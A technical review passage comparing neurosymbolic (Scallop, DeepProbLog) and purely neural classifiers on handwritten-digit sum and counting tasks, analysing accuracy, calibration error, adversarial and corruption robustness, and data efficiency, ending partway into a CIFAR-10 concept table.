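# Neurosymbolic and Purely Neural Classifiers on Logic Tasks: Accuracy, Calibration, Robustness and Fair Comparison

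## The two kinds of classifier and how assurance is measured

A neurosymbolic classifier labels an input in two stages. A neural network first recognises named things in the input, such as the digit in an image, and a human-written program then works out the label from them. A purely neural classifier uses only learned layers to get from the raw input to the label. Both kinds learn from labelled examples and can attempt the same tasks, which raises the question of which deserves more trust.

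Most comparisons have measured only accuracy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison by a group centred on Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory. They trained both kinds of classifier on the same data and used the same network to process the input. They then checked whether stated confidence matched actual accuracy and how accurate the classifiers remained on damaged or hostile inputs. For speech, they also checked whether the classifiers worked equally well for different groups of speakers.

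### One task, two designs

The standard small example is adding handwritten digits. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits, from 0 to 18. The training data don't label the individual digits.

In a purely neural classifier, a backbone turns the images into features, which are numbers that summarise the pixels. A head, made of a few more learned layers, turns the features into 19 scores, one per possible sum. Softmax then makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) compares its neurosymbolic system with a network of this kind. No part of the network represents addition, so it has to learn from examples which of the hundred digit pairs belong in the same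 class, such as 3 with 5 and 7 with 1.

The neurosymbolic classifier for the same task has ten outputs per image, one for each digit. The digits are its concepts, the named symbols that the network passes to the symbolic program. The program is a single rule: the sum of two images is Z if the first shows N1, the second shows N2, and Z equals N1 plus N2. The program receives these symbols rather than pixels and does the addition, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

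For their digit tasks, Richards and colleagues used the same backbone in both classifiers, a small convolutional network that turns each image into 1,024 numbers. They changed only what came after it, using a two-layer learned head in one classifier and a program in the other. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), a later study of attacks on training data, uses the same design and also keeps the data partitions and optimisation identical. With these held fixed, a difference in results probably comes from the step from features to label.

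### From concept probabilities to a label

The network gives a probability for each digit, but the rule needs definite digits. The usual bridge is to run the program on every possible combination of concept values and add up the probabilities of the combinations that give the label:

P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[program(z) = y]

Here x is the input, y is a label and z is one assignment of values to all the concepts. The last term is 1 if z is a proof of y, meaning that the program derives y from z, and 0 otherwise. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), by De Smet and De Raedt, generalises this formula by defining inference as the sum, over all interpretations, of a logic function times a neural belief. In digit addition, the logic function is the 0-or-1 term and the belief is the network's probability. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) adopts this definition because it covers well-known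 systems that otherwise look quite different.

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2. The network gives the first image the probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the second image 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the two readings are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of the two digits' probabilities. The sum 2 has three proofs: 0+2 with probability 0.01, 1+1 with 0.49, and 2+0 with 0.04. The probability that the sum is 2 is therefore 0.54.

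Training works backwards from the same number. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, here −log 0.54 if the true sum is 2. Manhaeve and colleagues split the effect of a network weight θ on this loss into three factors:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P · Σ_i (∂P/∂p_i · ∂p_i/∂θ)

The first factor is how the loss changes with the probability of the label. The second is how that probability changes with each digit probability p_i, which the program determines. The third is how each digit probability changes with the weight, which ordinary backpropagation computes. The program has no learnable parameters in this task, but error signals pass through it.

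In the example, the second image is a 1 with probability 0.7, so each unit of probability added to "the first image is a 1" raises the probability of the sum 2 by 0.7. A unit added to "the first image is a 0" raises it by only 0.1. With softmax outputs, the resulting update pushes the first image's probabilities from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) towards (0.02, 0.91, 0.07), which are the probabilities of the three digits given that the sum is 2. So the sum label, the program and the network's current prediction for the other image together act as a soft label for each digit.

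A single sum rarely determines both digits, but a large set of sums can. A sum of 0 has only one proof, so the network can learn what a 0 looks like from those pairs, and then learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that sum to 1. This works only if the labels are informative enough. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the known sum with a third image, the network soon classified every image as 0, since 0+0=0 satisfies the rule. This is an extreme example of a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the program even though its concepts have the wrong meaning.

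### Exact, truncated and sampled reasoning

Two images of digits from 0 to 9 have 100 possible readings, and five have 100,000. With five images, the sum 22 has 6,000 proofs, one for each reading that adds up to it. Systems differ mainly in how they handle this growth.

DeepProbLog, the system of Manhaeve and colleagues, computes the full sum. It selects the rules and facts that bear on the query, turns them into a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit is used to compute both the probability and the gradients. Compilation is the slowest step. For adding two digits, it took about 0.01 seconds per example, against 0.002 for running the network and the circuit. For the largest program in the paper, a simplified poker game, it took 1.3 seconds. Storing circuits for reuse saves time, because adding two digits needs only 19 of them,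 one per sum. Even with reuse, the general problem, weighted model counting, remains #P-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

Li, Huang and Naik (2023) describe Scallop as a full programming language. It keeps only the k most probable proofs of each label, where the probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its facts. The programmer chooses k, and Li and colleagues recommend 3 as a reasonable starting value for both speed and learning.

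*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different method, ISED, for programs that the training procedure cannot see inside, such as ordinary Python code or a call to a large language model. ISED draws digits at random according to the network's probabilities, runs the program on each draw, and adds up the probabilities of the draws that led to each label. The paper applies all three systems to one small addition problem. The table below does the same with the probabilities used above, for k=1 and for three draws that happen to be 1+1, 1+0 and 2+1.

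| Sum | Proofs | All proofs (DeepProbLog) | Best proof (Scallop, k=1) | Three draws (ISED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0+0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0+1, 1+0 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0+2, 1+1, 2+0 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1+2, 2+1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2+2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

All three pick the sum 2, so their accuracy is the same, but their confidence differs. Only the full sum yields a probability distribution. With k=1, almost a fifth of the probability is missing, and rescaling those scores to add up to 1 would give the sum 2 a probability of 0.60 instead of the exact 0.54. ISED does rescale its scores, but it divides them by their Euclidean length, so their squares add up to 1 and the scores themselves do not. Here that gives 0.93 for the sum 2 and 0.26 for each of the sums 1 and 3.

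The effect of truncation depends on how concentrated the network's digit probabilities are. If the network gives the right digit 0.99 in both images, the best proof alone holds 0.98 of the total probability, and truncation changes almost nothing. If it gives each of the ten digits 0.1, the top three proofs of every sum together hold only 0.51 of the total probability. Truncation therefore distorts confidence most on hard inputs, where a user would want it to be accurate.

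No system is best overall on speed and accuracy. In tests by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, DeepProbLog reached 95.1% accuracy at adding two digits, while Scallop averaged 91.2% and ISED 80.3%, both with large differences between runs. With four digits, DeepProbLog ran out of time, ISED reached 94.1%, and Scallop reached 80.1% with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. With sixteen images, ISED's accuracy fell to about 8%, even with 1,600 draws per example. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, timed DeepProbLog and Scallop on several tasks. Training times for two-digit addition were almost the same, at 5.8 and 6.5 milliseconds per example, but on a simple question about shapes in a picture, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13.

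Richards and colleagues chose Scallop as a compromise and tested it with k between 1 and 20, so their results are specifically about top-k reasoning. The 2026 backdoor study used DeepProbLog, so its neurosymbolic classifiers do not have the missing-probability problem.

### What counts as assurance

Assurance is evidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. Richards and colleagues take the concept from a survey of the requirements for AI in critical applications and divide it into five parts: interpretability, calibration, robustness to corruption, robustness to attack, and equal performance across users.

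They do not put a number on interpretability. They rank a system higher if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached the answer. By that standard, the neurosymbolic classifier ranks higher whatever the experimental results, because it always has concepts to inspect. However, inspection can show that these concepts do not mean what their names suggest.

Equal performance across users has a simple measure. The authors sort users into those whose group is well represented in the training data and those whose group is not, and take the absolute difference in accuracy:

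performance gap = |acc_majority − acc_minority|

A gap of 0 is ideal. It says nothing about the level, since a classifier that fails everyone equally also scores 0.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence, meaning the score of the label it picks, matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Confidence varies continuously, so in practice one sorts the predictions into bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin B_m one then compares the average confidence, conf(B_m), with the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m). With n predictions in total, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

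ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap:

MCE = max_m |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Both are 0 for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Take 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 75 | 0.95 | 69 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
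| 0.3–0.4 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The ECE is 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.065. The MCE is 0.45 and comes entirely from five predictions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, explains that the ECE weights bins to correct for their unequal sizes, which makes the figure more stable and less prone to outliers. It also recommends the MCE for risk-averse applications, where an average could hide a large error.

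In the bottom row of the example, the predictions are mostly right but the confidence is low. Top-k reasoning can produce this pattern because it discards proofs, so the winning label loses part of its score and drops into a lower bin. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) defines calibration for outputs that add up to 1, a condition that top-k scores need not meet. Richards and colleagues blame this for the poor MCE of their neurosymbolic classifiers on digit addition.

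Purely neural classifiers can also be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern one of 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss, which a network can keep lowering by becoming more confident even after it gets nearly all its training examples right. A neurosymbolic classifier trained on the same kind of loss can lower it in the same way, even if its program is fixed. However, the 2021 paper found some modern families of neural networks that are both highly accurate and well calibrated, and Guo and colleagues could often correct overconfidence after training by adjusting a single number, a method called temperature scaling.

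### Attacks and corruptions

An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and, if it has one, its symbolic program. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker can use the same method to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, then adjust the pixels to raise it. Repeating this in small steps gives a strong attack called projected gradient descent. In a neurosymbolic classifier, the calculation runs back through the program to the digit probabilities, as in training, and from there to the pixels.

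A perturbation budget keeps the changes small. Richards and colleagues measure it in the L∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any one pixel. In their digit experiments, the budget was 0.03 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, or about eight of the 255 grey levels in a normal image file. The attack took 100 steps, and after each one it reduced any pixel change that exceeded the budget to the limit. On photographs of leaves, a budget of 0.03 made every classifier fail completely, so they cut it to 0.007 to allow a comparison.

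They report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes:

attack success rate = (acc − acc_adv) / acc

Here acc is accuracy on untouched inputs and acc_adv is accuracy when the attacker alters every input. The second quantity has a name of its own, and follows from the first:

accuracy under attack = acc × (1 − attack success rate)

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier falls from 90% to 60% accuracy under attack and another falls from 70% to 50%. The attack success rates are 33% and 29%, so the second looks more robust, but the first still gets more inputs right. A weak classifier has less accuracy to lose, and anyone relying on the system will probably care more about its accuracy under attack.

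Corruptions are damage without an enemy, such as fog, blur or rotation. The corruption success rate has the same form, with accuracy on the damaged inputs in place of accuracy under attack:

corruption success rate = (acc − acc_cor) / acc

For the digits, Richards and colleagues used a public set of MNIST images with 15 kinds of corruption. They also describe a backdoor attack, in which an attacker tampers with a share of the training data and plants a trigger for later use. This attack needs a separate measure.

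### Why rules should help, and why that needed testing

Rules can leave a network less to learn. If a person supplies the arithmetic, the network only has to tell ten digits apart and should need fewer examples. Manhaeve and colleagues found this in their first experiment. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 97.2% accuracy and the purely neural network 93.5%. With 300 pairs, they reached 67.2% and 23.6%, although the DeepProbLog result varied by 25 points between runs. Li and colleagues report a larger difference in a simplified Pac-Man maze. The Scallop version succeeded in 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while a purely neural player reached 84.9% after 50,000. They note that the comparison was uneven because the Scallop program contained the rules of the game, which the neural player had to discover.

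It is then natural to expect neurosymbolic classifiers to be more robust. A learned head only approximates addition, based on the pairs in its training data, and an attacker can search for inputs where the approximation fails. A written rule for addition has no such inputs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that a user can also trace which symbols produced a prediction and correct the ones that are wrong. They add that an explicit rule can enforce a requirement when the classifier is used, whereas a penalty during training only encourages it.

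All of this concerns the second stage. The first is still a neural network, and correct arithmetic on a misread digit gives a wrong sum. If a network reads single digits with 99% accuracy, it gets all five digits of a longer sum right only about 95% of the time, and an attacker needs to make it misread just one. Marra and colleagues say that a guarantee holds only if the specification captures what the user wants and the symbols keep their intended meaning. They add that a trace through the rules does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

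There were decent arguments on both sides but, until recently, little measurement. Richards and colleagues note that many papers claim neurosymbolic systems are trustworthy, but few studies had tested more than one aspect of trustworthiness. Many earlier studies also compared a neurosymbolic system that could do the task with a neural network that could not. A classifier that fails at the task will usually do badly on calibration and robustness too, so tests are more informative when both kinds start from about the same accuracy.

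## Adding and counting handwritten digits

Digit tasks are the most favourable case for written rules, because a person can write the program exactly and the network only has to recognise ten symbols. Richards and colleagues used two such tasks, each with groups of two, three and five images. In the first, the label is the sum of the digits in the group. In the second, it is the number of images that show a 3 or a 4.

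Both classifiers use a residual network as their backbone, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. The learned head or the Scallop program then picks the label, which for five images is one of 46 sums or one of six counts. Richards and colleagues trained one neurosymbolic version with k=3, keeping three proofs per label, and another with k=5. The two kinds of classifier share a backbone design, but each trains its own weights through its own second stage, so the backbones can learn different features.

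The attack budget of 0.03 applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can alter every image in a group of five as strongly as it could alter a single image. The corruption test applies each kind of corruption at only one strength.

### Sums of two, three and five digits

The table gives the results for sums. Accuracy under attack follows from the accuracy and the attack success rate.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Corruption success |
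|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purely neural | 0.984 | 0.012 | 0.377 | 0.080 | 0.905 | 0.378 |
| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.942 | 0.200 |
| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.483 | 0.049 | 0.938 | 0.263 |
| 3 | Purely neural | 0.975 | 0.019 | 0.687 | 0.181 | 0.799 | 0.483 |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.626 | 0.066 | 0.913 | 0.353 |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.453 | 0.067 | 0.912 | 0.352 |
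| 5 | Purely neural | 0.283 | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.991 | 0.003 | 0.584 |
| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.963 | 0.030 | 0.722 | 0.104 | 0.863 | 0.479 |
| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.968 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.113 | 0.859 | 0.476 |

With two or three images, accuracy and ECE are practically the same for both kinds of classifier. With three images, however, the attack lowers the purely neural classifier's accuracy by 18%, to about 80%, and the neurosymbolic classifiers' accuracy by less than 7%, to 91%. Damaged images also reduce the performance of the purely neural classifier more.

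These figures are reported without the variation between training runs, so small differences may not be reliable. With two images, for instance, the two neurosymbolic versions have the same accuracy but differ by 0.063 in corruption success. The difference in attack success with three images is nearly twice as large.

With five images, the purely neural classifier's accuracy drops to 28.3%, while the neurosymbolic ones stay above 96%. The neural classifier's attack success rate of 0.991 is weak evidence about its robustness, because it was already wrong on 72% of untouched inputs and probably got many of the others right by a narrow margin. Its failure to add five digits even without an attack is the result that needs explaining.

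### Why the network failed at five images

Richards and colleagues attribute the failure partly to class imbalance. If digits are drawn at random, only one sequence in 100,000 adds up to 0, while 6,000 in 100,000 add up to 22. A network is therefore trained on very few examples of the extreme sums.

However, the extreme sums are just as rare in the test data. The sums from 0 to 9 and from 36 to 45 make up 20 of the 46 labels but only 4% of the groups, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 96%. The same purely neural design also reached 97.5% on the counting task, which is very unbalanced too. About a fifth of the digits are 3s or 4s, so roughly 74% of five-image groups contain at most one of them, and only about one group in 3,000 contains five. Imbalance may have made learning harder, but it can't explain the collapse by itself.

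A better explanation is that the head had too few examples for the number of digit combinations. Richards and colleagues do not state the size of their training sets. The usual practice, which Li and colleagues followed, is to use each of the 60,000 MNIST training images once, giving 30,000 pairs or 20,000 groups of three. *Dolphin* (2024), which describes another neurosymbolic system, has 12,000 training groups of five. If Richards and colleagues did the same, their purely neural classifiers had roughly this much to learn from:

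| Task | Training groups | Combinations to tell apart | Groups per combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 | 30,000 | 100 | 300 | 0.984 |
| Sum of 3 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.975 |
| Sum of 3, 25% of the data | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.931 |
| Sum of 3, 10% of the data | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.279 |
| Sum of 3, 5% of the data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.178 |
| Sum of 5 | 12,000 | 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.283 |
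| Count in 5 | 12,000 | 32 | 375 | 0.975 |

Counting has only 32 combinations because each of the five images either shows a 3 or 4 or does not. The network did well whenever it saw each combination at least five times, and badly when it saw each one twice or less. It also failed on sums of three digits when data were scarce, so the failure is not specific to five images. It did learn something about the sum of five digits, since its accuracy was above the 6% it would have got by always answering 22.

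An older experiment supports this explanation. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2016), in *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds*, trained four purely neural designs of similar size to add digits, using 10,000 groups of images and one output for each possible sum. Two designs joined the raw images before processing them. The other two pooled information across the images in a way that ignores their order. With three digits, placing the images side by side eventually worked well, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute to the training set containing most of the possible orderings. With six digits, the joined network memorised its training images. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only made it predict sums close to the average. The pooled networks got more than 80% of the six-digit sums right.

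So purely neural classifiers can add more than five digits, even with fewer training groups and a similar imbalance between labels, provided they combine the images in a suitable way. *Deep Sets* (2017) later applied the same idea to groups of up to ten digits, with 100,000 training groups. The 2016 network is not an exact match for the failed PNNL classifier, because it joined raw pixels, whereas the PNNL head receives features. Pooling also builds part of the solution into the network, namely that order is irrelevant.

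The failed classifier's confidence also suggests that it memorised its training examples. An ECE of 0.345 at an accuracy of 0.283 implies an average confidence of about 0.63, assuming that the classifier was generally overconfident. A network that had barely started to learn would normally have low confidence, because it would spread its probability over many plausible sums. High confidence with poor accuracy on new images is typical of overfitting.

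Training problems remain a possible explanation. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) describes a purely neural baseline much like the PNNL one. A shared encoder processes eight digit images, and a two-layer head takes the joined outputs and predicts a yes-or-no label. All the digits are 1s or 2s, so there are only 256 combinations, and the training set has 20,000 examples. Median accuracy across 150 datasets exceeded 98%, but some networks failed to converge. The five-image result from Richards and colleagues could be an unlucky run of this kind, and they do not report the number of training passes for the digit tasks. But their networks failed consistently on small three-image training sets, where the spread in accuracy rounds to zero. The most likely cause is a head with no built-in structure, trained on too few examples.

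### Counting 3s and 4s

Counting makes a better test than adding because both kinds of classifier can do it, even with five images.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Corruption success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purely neural | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.396 | 0.054 | 0.940 | 0.102 |
| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.576 | 0.032 | 0.961 | 0.067 |
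| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.646 | 0.036 | 0.957 | 0.065 |
| 3 | Purely neural | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 0.889 | 0.155 |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.987 | 0.011 | 0.626 | 0.045 | 0.943 | 0.088 |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.719 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.101 |
| 5 | Purely neural | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.314 | 0.669 | 0.278 |
| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.650 | 0.090 | 0.893 | 0.145 |
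| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.985 | 0.014 | 0.684 | 0.071 | 0.915 | 0.134 |

On clean images, the largest difference in accuracy is one percentage point, with five images and k=5. Under attack, the same two classifiers differ far more than their clean accuracy would suggest. The purely neural one loses 31.4% of its accuracy and gets 67% of inputs right, while the neurosymbolic one loses 7.1% and gets 92% right.

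The neurosymbolic classifiers' advantage also grows with the number of images. Their accuracy under attack is higher by about two percentage points with two images, five with three, and 22 to 25 with five. Corruption success follows a similar pattern, and with five images the purely neural classifier loses about twice as large a share of its accuracy as the neurosymbolic ones do.

### How often the attack breaks a single image

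The difference grows partly because more images give the attacker more chances. Richards and colleagues did not do the following rough calculation, which separates that effect from any weakness in the second stage. It assumes that images fail independently.

Suppose the attacker can break any one image with probability f, and that one broken image is enough to spoil the label. A group of n images then survives with probability (1 − f)^n, so

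attack success rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

and therefore

f = 1 − (1 − attack success rate)^(1/n)

*Deep Sets* applies the same formula to ordinary mistakes. If each digit has a 1% chance of being misread, a group of 50 contains at least one misread digit about 40% of the time. More recent work uses the formula as a baseline for long sums. *Casper* (2026), which tests sums of up to 1,024 digits, compares its results with 0.995^n, the accuracy expected on a sum of n digits from a network that reads single digits with 99.5% accuracy. For 1,024 digits, that is 0.6%.

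The formula fits the clean PNNL results well. The k=3 accuracies on sums of two, three and five digits correspond to error rates of 0.70%, 0.74% and 0.75% per image. For the purely neural classifier, the rates are 0.80% with two images and 0.84% with three. In these two cases, the learned head adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the per-image error on clean images.

Under attack, the implied failure rates per image are:

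| Images | Sum, purely neural | Sum, neurosymbolic k=3 | Count, purely neural | Count, neurosymbolic k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | – | 2.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

The neurosymbolic classifier's per-image rates hardly change as the groups grow. For sums, a constant rate of 2.2% predicts attack success rates of 0.044, 0.065 and 0.105, and the measured ones are 0.045, 0.066 and 0.104. The classifier therefore loses accuracy on larger groups about as fast as it would if the attack succeeded on each image independently and the program added no weakness of its own. The rates are lower for counting because many misreadings, such as mistaking a 7 for a 1, change a sum but not a count of 3s and 4s.

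The purely neural classifiers' per-image rates rise with the number of images. If the 4.1% rate from two-image sums still held with three images, the attack success rate would be 0.118, but it was 0.181. The increase is larger for counting, where a constant 2.7% rate would give 0.130 with five images, but the measured value was 0.314.

This suggests that the learned head adds a weakness of its own. A written rule changes its answer only when the predicted digits change, but a learned head responds to continuous features, so small shifts in several images might change its answer even if none of them would change a predicted digit. With more images, there are more features that can shift. Richards and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the operation the head has learned becomes more vulnerable as its input grows.

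The calculation doesn't prove this. The two backbones were trained separately, so the purely neural one may have learned more fragile features. The difference would also widen if the attack worked less well through a symbolic program, though that would not obviously make the purely neural rates rise with group size.

When images are corrupted rather than attacked, the purely neural classifier's implied failure rate per image on sums is 21% with two images and 20% with three. It reads damaged images worse than the neurosymbolic classifier, whose rates with three images are between 11% and 14%, but it gets no worse with an extra image. Unlike an attack, random damage is not aimed at weak points in the head. The independence assumption is less reliable here, because every image in a group may have the same kind of damage.

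### Training on less data

Richards and colleagues also trained both classifiers on 5%, 10% and 25% of the data, using groups of three images and k=3. They reported a spread for these results but not for the full-data results.

| Task | Share of data | Accuracy: neural / neurosymbolic | Attack success: neural / neurosymbolic | Accuracy under attack: neural / neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5% | 0.178 / 0.917 | 0.724 / 0.115 | 0.049 / 0.812 |
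| Sum | 10% | 0.279 / 0.945 | 0.739 / 0.096 | 0.073 / 0.854 |
| Sum | 25% | 0.931 / 0.964 | 0.335 / 0.081 | 0.619 / 0.886 |
| Count | 5% | 0.930 / 0.950 | 0.267 / 0.095 | 0.682 / 0.860 |
| Count | 10% | 0.960 / 0.968 | 0.199 / 0.078 | 0.769 / 0.892 |
| Count | 25% | 0.978 / 0.978 | 0.120 / 0.075 | 0.861 / 0.905 |

The last row is the cleanest comparison in the digit experiments because both classifiers have an accuracy of 0.978 and an ECE of 0.018, so neither measure can explain the difference under attack. The attack success rate is 0.120 for the purely neural classifier, with a spread of 0.01, and 0.075 for the neurosymbolic one, with a spread that rounds to zero. The neurosymbolic classifier's advantage is real but modest, at about four points of accuracy under attack.

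The neurosymbolic classifier's advantage is larger with less data. On the counting task, it is as accurate under attack when trained on 5% of the data as the purely neural classifier is when trained on 25%. Its lead in clean accuracy with 5% of the data is only two points. For this task, the rule reduces the data needed for robustness much more than the data needed for clean accuracy.

With 5% of the data, the neurosymbolic classifier gets 91.7% of sums right and the purely neural one 17.8%. On counts, the neurosymbolic classifier leads by only two points with the same share of the data. Yet the two tasks are similarly unbalanced. With three images, the most common sum is about 75 times as frequent as the rarest, and the most common count is about 64 times as frequent as the rarest. These results cast doubt on Richards and colleagues' conclusion that neurosymbolic methods save data mainly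 when the classes are unbalanced. The tasks differ far more in their number of combinations, which is 1,000 for sums and eight for counts. A rule seems to save the most data when the learned head would otherwise have to see a great many combinations.

The neurosymbolic classifier needs enough data too. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (2026) tests Scallop on three-digit sums in a small setting, marked n = 100. Average accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, depending on the batch size, with standard deviations of 14 to 18 points. The program was correct in every run, but the network did not reliably learn to read the digits.

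Longer sums are also a problem for Scallop. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) gave several neurosymbolic systems 5,000 training groups each. Scallop averaged 88.9% on sums of four digits, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and 8.4% on sums of sixteen. It ran out of time on sums of 64. The paper's own method splits a long sum into a tree of smaller ones. It reached 83.8% with sixteen digits, close to the 85% expected from a network that reads single digits with 99% accuracy. The neurosymbolic advantage that grows between two and five images therefore can't be extrapolated to much longer sums, at least with Scallop, because its own training breaks down at some point as sums get longer.

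### The worst-case calibration error

MCE is the only measure on which the neurosymbolic classifiers usually do worse. With full training data, their MCE is higher than the purely neural classifier's in ten of twelve comparisons, all except the k=3 and k=5 versions on three-image sums. With reduced data, it is higher in four of six. The exceptions are sums with 5% and 10% of the data, where the purely neural classifier had failed to learn the task.

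The large calibration errors affect few predictions. The worst bin's gap (the MCE), weighted by its share of the predictions, cannot exceed the ECE, so that share is at most the ECE divided by the MCE. For two-image sums with k=3, the ECE is 0.012 and the MCE is 0.647, so the worst bin holds at most 1.9% of the predictions. For five-image sums with k=3, the limit is 4.2%. However, the affected predictions may well be the doubtful ones that a user would want to send to a person.

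Small bins also make MCE unstable. For counting with 25% of the data, the neurosymbolic MCE is 0.480 with a spread of 0.26, while the purely neural one is 0.349 with a spread of 0.08. Any single comparison could be due to chance, although the tendency across all the tests is fairly clear.

Richards and colleagues attribute the calibration error to the probability lost when top-k reasoning discards proofs. If this were the main cause, keeping fewer proofs at inference should increase MCE. They ran a test that bears on this, although they designed it for a different purpose.

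### Changing k after training

Richards and colleagues took classifiers trained with k=3 or more and tested them with k=1, so that the program kept only the best proof for each label. They wanted to know whether unlikely proofs gave an attacker more ways to cause a wrong answer, in which case dropping them should make the classifier harder to attack.

It made almost no difference to the digit results, which match those of the three-image classifiers. On sums, attack success fell from 0.066 to 0.062 for the k=3 version and from 0.067 to 0.065 for the k=5 version. On counts, it stayed at 0.045 for k=3 and fell from 0.050 to 0.048 for k=5. Accuracy changed by at most 0.003 on either task.

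The exception was the k=5 version on sums, where MCE rose from 0.453 to 0.698 and corruption success from 0.352 to 0.393. The paper's text describes the differences as near zero, which does not fit these two figures. The missing-probability explanation predicts the rise in MCE, but the MCE of the k=3 version on sums barely moved, from 0.626 to 0.625, and neither counting version changed by more than 0.001. Truncation may contribute to the poor MCE, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

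The study's other tasks showed the same result. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, attack success fell by 0.001 and nothing else changed. The program for that task identifies each class from a single row in a table of concepts, so it has few alternative proofs to discard. On leaf photographs, every figure was identical to three decimal places. On spoken words, attack success rose from 0.849 to 0.851 with k=15, and the performance gap between well-represented and under-represented speakers shrank from 0.026 to 0.022 with k=20. This last change appears as 0.04 in the text, ten times the difference in the tables.

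This is likely because a trained network is usually confident about its concepts, so the best proof holds most of the probability. A low k is therefore attractive when running the trained network, since extra proofs can take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues found that one training pass through the data for four-digit sums took 77 seconds with k=3 and 4,329 seconds with k=10.

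## Classifying photographs, leaves, speech and aircraft through named attributes

In the digit tasks, the program does arithmetic that a network would otherwise have to learn from examples. Other programs only describe categories, for instance birds as animals with feathers and wings, and look up the one that best fits the concepts the network predicts. Richards and colleagues tested such programs on photographs, leaves and spoken words, again with the same backbone in both classifiers. The results favour rules much less than the digit results do.

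### Eleven concepts for ten classes

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. Richards and colleagues wrote a table that gives each class a yes or no for each of 11 concepts. Both classifiers use ResNet18, a standard residual network. The table below lists the concepts of each class and the classes that differ from it in only one concept.

| Class | Concepts present | Classes one concept away |
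|---|---|---|
| Airplane | wheels, wings, transportation | Automobile |
| Automobile | wheels, transportation | Airplane, ship, truck |
| Ship | transportation | Automobile |
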